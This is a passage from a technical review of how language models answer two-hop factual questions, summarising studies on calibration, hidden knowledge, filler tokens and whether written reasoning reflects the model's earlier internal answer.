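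Asking a chat model to check its answer doesn't avoid the problem. Across six models, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the probability of judging an answer true was about 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own than when the user supplied it.

A miscalibrated probability can still help to separate right answers from wrong ones. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested this in tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 1,000 questions from each of PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured how concentrated the probability was over the 100 most likely first tokens:

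$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, so $\phi$ is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if the probability is spread evenly. The AUROC averaged 0.82 over models and datasets, with averages of 0.88 on PopQA and 0.76 on TriviaQA. An AUROC of 0.82 means that when a right answer and a wrong answer are picked at random, the right one has a higher $\phi$ about 82% of the time. In the other pairs, the wrong answer scored at least as high, so low-confidence correct answers and confident errors are both fairly common.

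This score can also rank the two Vienna examples in the wrong order. The mixed-words case scores lower (0.50) than the rival-capitals case (0.60) because it spreads its probability over more tokens, even though it separates Vienna from other capitals much better.

A well-calibrated score may still be poor at separating true claims from false ones. If half of a set of claims are true, a model that gives every claim a 50% probability is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the true ones. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this problem with English true-or-false claims in *Truth in Contrast*. The probability of the whole sentence had a calibration error of 0.123 but an AUROC of only 0.552, barely better than chance. A score based on the difference between the sentence's probability after a "factual" introduction and after a "non-factual" one had a higher calibration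 error (0.158) but a much better AUROC (0.778).

When a model writes out its reasoning, its confidence in the final answer can also be misleading. The model can give its final number a probability near 1 because the number follows from the written steps, even if one of those steps is wrong. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of maths problems. In all 15 combinations, averaging the token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower calibration error than using the answer's tokens alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the error was 0.053 instead of 0.166. A model that names a capital directly has no written steps to include in the average, so this method can't correct its confidence.

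### When is knowledge hidden?

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues give hidden knowledge a precise definition in *Inside-Out* (2025). They start with a list of correct and plausible but wrong answers to a question, and a score $S$ for each answer. The model's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with } S(\text{correct}) > S(\text{wrong})}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}$$

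The full definition averages $K$ over different wordings of the question. A value of 1 means perfect knowledge.

External scores use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues used the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. For the internal score, they trained a linear classifier to recognise correct answers from the model's vectors after the model had processed the question and answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

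Researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The internal score was better for every model and question type, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Two answers were correct and four were wrong, which made eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer had the higher generation probability in three pairs ($K = 0.375$), while the classifier ranked it higher in all eight.

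For 7.2% of questions (9% in another version of the paper), the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The classifier had an easier task, though, because it only had to recognise an answer it was given.

By this definition, a correct answer that ranks first by a small margin is not hidden knowledge. Suppose the only correct answer to the question about the capital of Pelé's country of birth is Brasília, and the model gives it 30% and every other capital less. The model's own probabilities then rank the correct answer above every incorrect one, so $K$ is already 1 and no internal score can improve on it. The definition depends only on the order of the answers, so a lead of 1 percentage point counts as much as a lead of 80.

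A correct answer with a small lead may lose it when the question is reworded. Suppose the wrong answers are three other capitals. If Brasília comes first with two wordings but falls behind only Lisbon with two others, $K$ is $(1 + 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3})/4 = 0.83$. If an internal score ranked Brasília first every time, the model would have hidden knowledge after all. *Inside-Out* used a single wording of each question, so it didn't test this.

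A lucky guess can also have a $K$ of 1, so Gekhman and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess. At least one of the 1,000 samples was correct for 44.3% of questions, but the classifier picked a correct sample for only 23.7%. The researchers suggest that guessing may still explain the difference, although the classifier could also have missed some real knowledge.

### Does a clearer bridge give a more confident answer?

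A literature search found no study that relates how readable the bridge entity is to the probability of the final answer, although one may exist. The closest match, *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, measured how well probes could read the intermediate entities in long chains and how often the model reached the right endpoint, but it does not report the probability of the model's answers.

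The indirect evidence is mixed. When Patel and colleagues doubled the strength of the bridge's features in Gemma-2-2B, the correct capital became more probable. In their work on layer-order inversion, Liu and colleagues propose that recalling an early hop makes recall of later hops more likely. Both suggest that a stronger bridge should lead to a more confident answer. But Biran and colleagues found the bridge no more readable when Llama 3 8B succeeded than when it failed, so the bridge's readability alone may be a poor predictor of the answer's final probability. Testing this would require measuring both on the same questions, including those the model gets wrong.

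### Six tests for one question

Suppose a model completes "The capital of the country where the footballer Pelé was born is" with "Brasília", to which it assigns a probability of 30%. The tests below could help explain the low probability. They should all use the same temperature, and the question should have only one correct answer.

The first step is to test each hop separately, with prompts such as "The footballer Pelé was born in the country of" and "The capital of Brazil is". If Brazil gets 35% and Brasília 90%, their product is 31.5%, so uncertainty about the country could explain the low confidence in the two-hop answer. If both get 90%, the product is 81%, and the low confidence comes from either combining the facts or the wording of the longer question. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) similarly compares the probability of a logical argument's conclusion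 with the product of its premises' probabilities. The product is only a rough guide, because a shortcut can raise the two-hop probability above it and the model gives some probability to other words after each prompt.

The next step is to divide Brasília's probability by the total for all capitals, as in the Vienna examples, and then repeat the calculation with large Brazilian cities added to the list. If Rio de Janeiro gets a large share of the probability, the model may have identified Brazil but only weakly recalled its capital. A list of capitals alone would not show this.

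The next step is to reword the question several times and record each capital's probability and rank, because rewording can change more than the model's choice of phrase. For 18 to 45 cases per model, Ruscio and Thompson found one prompt format that produced the right answer and another that didn't. About three quarters of the way through the network, they copied the last token's vector from the successful prompt into the failing one. The right token then ranked first in 56 to 89% of cases, compared with 0 to 12% when the vector came from a different question. The successful format had therefore given the later layers more support for that particular fact. These were single-hop questions, but the same could happen with two-hop questions.

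Replacing Pelé with an invented footballer shows how much the answer depends on Pelé himself. The test works best with two invented names, one that sounds Portuguese and one with no obvious origin. If Brasília stays at 30% with both, the word "footballer" or a general preference for Brasília may be enough to produce the answer. If it stays at 30% only with the Portuguese-sounding name, the model may be guessing from the name.

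Stating the country in the prompt removes the first hop, as in "Pelé was born in Brazil. The capital of the country where Pelé was born is". If the probability of "Brasília" rises from 30% to 90%, the model can find the capital once it has the country. If it stays at 30%, the problem probably lies in the second hop, the wording or the last layers. However, naming Brazil may also raise the probability of "Brazil" as the next word, leaving less for "Brasília".

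The last test requires access to the model's vectors. It uses the swap formula described earlier to replace Brazil with Japan at the "Pelé" token, then measures how probable Tokyo becomes. The best starting point is $s = 1$, which gives Japan the same strength that Brazil had, because the stronger swap in the Gemma experiment could hide a shortcut or a weak bridge. Repeating the swap with several countries would show whether Tokyo is unusually easy to recall.

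### What each cause predicts

In this table, a dagger marks a prediction for which researchers have run a similar test, but not on low-confidence correct answers to two-hop questions. The other entries are inferences.

| Cause of the low probability | Each hop alone | Capitals only | New wording | Invented name | Country stated | Japan swapped in ($s = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other words take probability | Both facts clear | Brasília's share is high | Probability changes†, order holds | Brasília falls | Stays low | Tokyo near 30% |
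| Last layers flatten the logits | Both may be low | Share rises only partly | Order holds | Brasília falls | May stay low | Tokyo near 30% |
| Country is uncertain | Brazil is low | Other countries' capitals are close | Order may change | Brasília falls | Rises sharply | Tokyo near 30% |
| Capital is uncertain | Brasília is low | Share is high until Rio is added | Rio stays close | Brasília and Rio fall | Stays low | Tokyo may be well above 30% |
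| Facts combine weakly | Both facts clear† | No clear prediction | May change a lot | Brasília falls | Rises sharply | Tokyo also low, but varies by country |
| Memorised link from Pelé to Brasília | Brazil may be low | No clear prediction | May change a lot | Brasília falls | Rises if the capital is known | Brasília stays high |
| Guess from the rest of the prompt | Brazil may be low | Common capitals are close | Order may change | Brasília stays near 30%† | Rises if the capital is known | Brasília may stay high |

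The daggers refer to Lv and colleagues' reworded one-hop questions, the studies of the compositionality gap, and Yang and colleagues' questions with the subject removed.

No single test identifies the cause. For example, stating the country should help both when the country is uncertain and when the facts combine weakly. Asking for the country alone separates the two, because the model's confidence in Brazil should be low only in the first case. Similarly, a swap at $s = 1$ leaves Tokyo's probability near 30% in three rows. Increasing $s$ should raise it further if the country was uncertain, but much less if probability was going to words such as "the" and "located".

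The tests are weakest at detecting flattened logits, which can look like real uncertainty in almost every column. Switching off entropy neurons would be a more direct check. If Brasília's probability rose sharply while the ranking of the capitals stayed the same, it would mean the last layers had been lowering the probability of an answer the model already favoured.

The answer "Brasília" is good evidence that the model knows both facts about Pelé and Brazil if both hops are clear, Brasília has most of the probability given to capitals, and replacing Pelé with an invented name removes Brasília's lead. It doesn't prove that the model combined the facts, because a memorised link between Pelé and Brasília could produce the same three results. Removing Brazil from the vector at "Pelé" without adding another country, as suggested earlier for world cities, would help to distinguish between these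 explanations.

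## Do larger models or written reasoning change the picture?

The largest models can answer some two-hop and even three-hop questions without writing anything down, but they still get many wrong. Written reasoning helps more directly, because once a model has written the name of a country, finding its capital is a one-hop question. Written reasoning also tends to raise the probability the model assigns to its final answer, whether or not that answer is right.

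### Does the second hop improve with size?

An early study of scale found that larger models got better at the first hop but not at the second. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They looked for signs of each hop inside the model rather than counting correct answers.

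For the first hop, they defined an entity recall score. At the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'", they applied the logit lens to the vector $x^{\ell}$ and took the log probability of the first token of the singer's name:

$$\text{recall}^{\ell} = \log\,\text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U\big)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

If the model identifies the singer, this score should be higher than for the same prompt about "Thriller", a Michael Jackson song. They also changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

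For the second hop, they used a consistency score. It compares the next-token probabilities for the two-hop prompt, $p_2$, with those for the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", $p_1$:

$$\text{consistency} = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2)$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy, which grows as the two distributions move apart. The researchers calculated whether changing the vector slightly to raise the recall score would also raise consistency, as it should if the model uses Stevie Wonder to find his mother. The consistency score compares whole distributions, so it can detect an effect too small to change the top-1 answer.

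The table gives the share of prompts with the expected increase, at the best layer for each test. Chance is 50%.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, compared with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

These percentages probably overstate how common the effects are. If the score rises for a real reason in a share $s$ of prompts and by chance in half of the rest, a result of 71% means $s + (1-s)/2 = 0.71$, so $s$ is 42%. The same calculation for the second hop gives 28% in the 7B model and 22% in the 70B model. The percentages also count a tiny increase the same as a large one.

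The results varied widely between types of question. When a prompt asked for the president of the country with a given national anthem, the second-hop test succeeded in more than 80% of cases at every model size. The researchers note that they tested only one layer at a time and one possible route, so they may have underestimated how often the models combine facts.

Later evidence on size is mixed. Llama 3.1 70B still had a compositionality gap of 65%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 80% on filtered questions with a country as the bridge. The flat second-hop result for Llama-2 is therefore not a limit on all larger models.

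A large model and a lot of training text don't guarantee the skill either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a puzzle that requires no stored facts. The prompt gives three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asks for a birth year that the model can find only by using one of those statements. No model reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy of guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, and changing the wording or architecture didn't help. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on more than 15 trillion tokens, so this result may not apply to widely used models of the same size.

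### Large models with filler tokens

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well large models from 2025 could answer two- and three-hop questions about real facts without writing out their reasoning. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro answered 18% of the three-hop questions correctly, and 34% with 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3 4 5" and so on) added to the prompt. Greenblatt also found that repeating a problem can improve performance on maths questions.

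The counting sequence is an example of filler tokens, which are text unrelated to the question. Each filler token has its own vector, which passes through all the layers and can take in information from the question. This lets the model do more computation without making the network deeper. If the model identifies Brazil in layer 20 at one filler token, later filler tokens can use that result only from layer 21 onwards, so filler can't make up for a first hop that finishes too late.

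Filler can still help if the model does several things in parallel, such as looking up two numbers at different dots. Brauer and colleagues tested this with two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (1 trillion), and the newer Kimi K2.5. These are some of their results:

| Task | Model | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add another to it | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
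| Recall two numbers and add them | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Recall two numbers and add them | Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 48% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |

The letter task is the closest to two-hop recall. It includes questions about the last letter of a state capital's name, so the model has to recall the capital first, although the second step is about spelling. Filler worked only when it came after the question, as expected, because tokens can't use information from later ones.

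The benefit of filler doesn't extend to every large model. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task, from 43% to 47%, but not on addition. In 2023, other researchers found no benefit from filler in the commercial models of the time. Brauer and colleagues did not test small models, so it is unclear whether filler would help a model with 8 billion parameters name the capital of Pelé's country.

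### What the dots contain

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to read the vectors at the filler tokens. On questions such as "the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon", the first number was most readable at the first few filler tokens and the second at later ones. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, the two numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had retrieved both facts but failed to combine them.

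To test whether the dots affect the answer, the researchers took what later tokens read from the dots in one question and copied it into a run on a second question. Both questions asked the model to add the same number, but to different recalled facts. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the possible answers in the second run, and it became the model's answer in 13% of cases. So the model uses information from the dots, but it still gets much of what it needs from elsewhere.

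A more targeted test used questions with two recalled numbers. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable moved the other question's answer by 65 places, compared with 70 for copying all the filler. Copying the remaining 41 positions moved it by 12 places.

The researchers could also recover intermediate values without knowing them in advance. For each question, they combined the lens readings across layers and filler tokens into one ranked list. For correctly answered questions, the intermediate values were among the top two candidates in 35–85% of cases, depending on the task and model. When another language model interpreted the top 50 tokens, the rate rose to 82–94%. Some of this gain comes from context, such as a chemical element's name beside a number. On DeepSeek V3's two-number questions, success fell from 82% to 36% when the interpreting model saw only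 the number tokens.

For the chains of equations, the values appeared at the filler dots in the same layer order as without filler. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the idea that filler spreads the usual computation over more tokens, while written steps let the model start again from an intermediate result.

### Why writing the country down helps

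When a model writes "Pelé was born in Brazil", "Brazil" becomes an ordinary input token. The model can then look up Brazil's capital starting from the first layer, just as it would if the user had named the country. It no longer matters if the bridge would have appeared too late or in the wrong form, or if the later layers lack the second fact. This fits the results of Balesni and colleagues, whose models could usually combine invented facts when they wrote out the middle step.

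Written reasoning also helps large models. On the multiple-choice questions in *Omanic* (2026), a set of multi-hop questions with labelled steps, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62% when told to answer directly and 77% with written reasoning. Its direct responses were on average nearly a quarter as long as its reasoned ones, so it may have written some of the steps even when told to answer directly.

Writing can also help a model recall a single fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on mostly one-hop questions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but the right one after listing the earlier kings.

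Some of the benefit of written reasoning doesn't depend on what the model writes. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of simple questions was 55.4%, compared with 45.7% without reasoning. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the extra tokens themselves made a difference. Lists of related facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

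This makes two-hop failures harder to diagnose. If a model names the capital correctly only after written reasoning, it may have needed help combining the facts or recalling the birthplace. Asking for the birthplace directly, without reasoning, would help to distinguish these cases. The least capable of the three models gained most, but it has 32 billion parameters, so the finding may not extend to small models.

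A forum post provides some preliminary evidence from two much smaller Qwen models, with about 0.5 and 0.6 billion parameters. Both named New York instead of Washington as the U.S. capital when told to answer in one word, but got it right when told to think step by step. Some attention heads that favoured the wrong answer attended to the words "one" and "word", which suggests that the instruction itself interfered with recall. However, the test used very few prompts and only one-hop questions, and one of the models correctly named Germany's capital under either instruction.

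Written reasoning can also introduce errors. A model that writes "Argentina" instead of "Brazil" will probably name Buenos Aires as the capital. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on the same set of simple questions. They found that 71.1% of final answers were correct when all the facts were right, but only 32.2% when at least one was wrong. Much of this gap arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the final answer. A smaller gap remained when they compared different attempts at the same question.

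### Answers that appear before the reasoning

A model that writes out its steps may have found the answer before writing any of them. Zahedi and colleagues tested this with 400 questions that Gemma-3-4B-it answered step by step. In one, they asked for the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House is. The J-lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 25, before the model had written "Australia".

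The multi-hop questions asked for a fact about the country where a celebrity was born, such as its capital or currency. An answer counted as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer, on any token before the reasoning began.

| Type of question | Correct out of 100 | Answer readable early, logit lens | Answer readable early, J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 80 | 89% | 92% |
| Multi-hop | 44 | 39% | 43% |
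| Deduction and state tracking | 73 | 53% | 63% |
| Putting objects in order | 61 | 7% | 5% |

The last two columns cover only correctly answered questions, so the multi-hop figures are based on 17 and 19 questions. Checking every layer and token gives an answer many chances to rank first. A plausible wrong answer had the same chances but ranked first in at most 5% of questions in the first three rows. For the ordering puzzles, the wrong answer ranked first more often than the right one, so the model probably worked out the order while writing.

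Zahedi and colleagues point out that their experiment doesn't show that the model uses the early answer. After writing "Australia", Gemma could look up the capital again and ignore the "Canberra" at the question mark. Their two-hop experiments are a reason for caution, because the model hardly used "Texas" at the last token of the Dallas question even though it was readable there. An early answer to a celebrity question could also come from a memorised link between the celebrity and the answer.

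The missing test is to replace the early answer in the vectors of the question, for example "Canberra" with "Lisbon", and then let the model write. If the model still writes "Australia" and then "Canberra", it probably doesn't depend on the early answer. If it writes "Australia" and then "Lisbon", the early answer has overridden the written step. If it writes "Portugal", the early answer has influenced the reasoning.

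Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran a related test on five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with about 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a statement about sport was plausible. A simple probe could usually predict the model's final answer from its vectors just before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task. The AUROC was lowest on logic questions, where written reasoning generally helped the models most.

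The researchers then pushed the models' vectors towards the opposite answer while the models were writing. This often changed the final answer, and did so more often than a push of the same size in an unrelated direction. In one case, the model claimed that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and used this to justify its new answer. But the push applied to every token after the prompt, including the final answer, so it could have changed that answer directly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models relied on what they had computed before writing.

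Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations, so the models often didn't need their written steps. Written reasoning could still mislead them. When Cox and colleagues supplied reasoning with a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers to questions about anachronisms. A model can have the right answer before it starts writing and still change it because of a mistake in the written reasoning.

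### Does written reasoning make the answer more confident?

The final answer usually becomes more probable after written reasoning, but the model may be no more likely to be right. In the earlier composer example, the model gave Austria a weight of 45% and Germany 30%. Suppose it assigns the same probabilities when it writes down a country, then assigns 95% to that country's capital. With greedy decoding, it writes "Austria" and then gives Vienna 95%, even though it has no new information about the composer. Its uncertainty is now in the probability of "Austria" instead of "Vienna".

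If the model samples its words at random, it answers Vienna in only about 43% of runs. In another 30%, it writes "Germany" and then gives Berlin a probability of 95%, which is a highly confident error if the composer was Austrian.

The increase can also reflect a real improvement. Suppose a model gives 90% to each of the two facts behind the Pelé question, but only 30% to Brasília when it has to combine them within its layers. Writing the country first then raises the overall probability of Brasília to about 81%. The final probability is high in both examples, but the country was uncertain only in the first. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher should also record the probability of the written country, or sample several responses and count how often each capital appears.

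In multiple-choice tests, the final probability can be misleading. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with reasoned ones in seven models, most with 7 to 11 billion parameters. All seven gave their chosen option a higher average probability after reasoning, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the calibration error rose from 0.11 to 0.28. On questions where the model chose the same option both times, it rose from 0.06 to 0.21. Accuracy on those questions can't have changed, so the whole increase came from changes in the probabilities. In the same comparison, the error rose in all seven models, though only slightly in some.

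The model's probability for the correct answer can be higher after written reasoning even when the reasoning contradicts that answer. One question asked which of four options was not a symptom of anaphylaxis. The model wrote that bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, was a symptom, then correctly chose it as the exception. It gave that answer a probability about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly.

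Two other papers offer less direct evidence for the same conclusion. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that written reasoning concentrated Gemma2-9B's probability on fewer next tokens. Its measurements included the words in "answer is", so part of the effect may come from a more predictable format. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), models that process images and text became almost certain of their answers after one round of reasoning and answering, but later rounds did not make them more accurate.

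*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) compares two models on a factual question whose correct answer is 1852. The model that answered directly gave that year a probability of 30.8%, while the one trained to reason before answering gave it 50.4%. Because the two models had different training, this comparison can't separate the effect of written reasoning from the effect of training. It also covers only one question. A similar increase for a small model's answer to the Pelé question is plausible, but none of these studies measured it.
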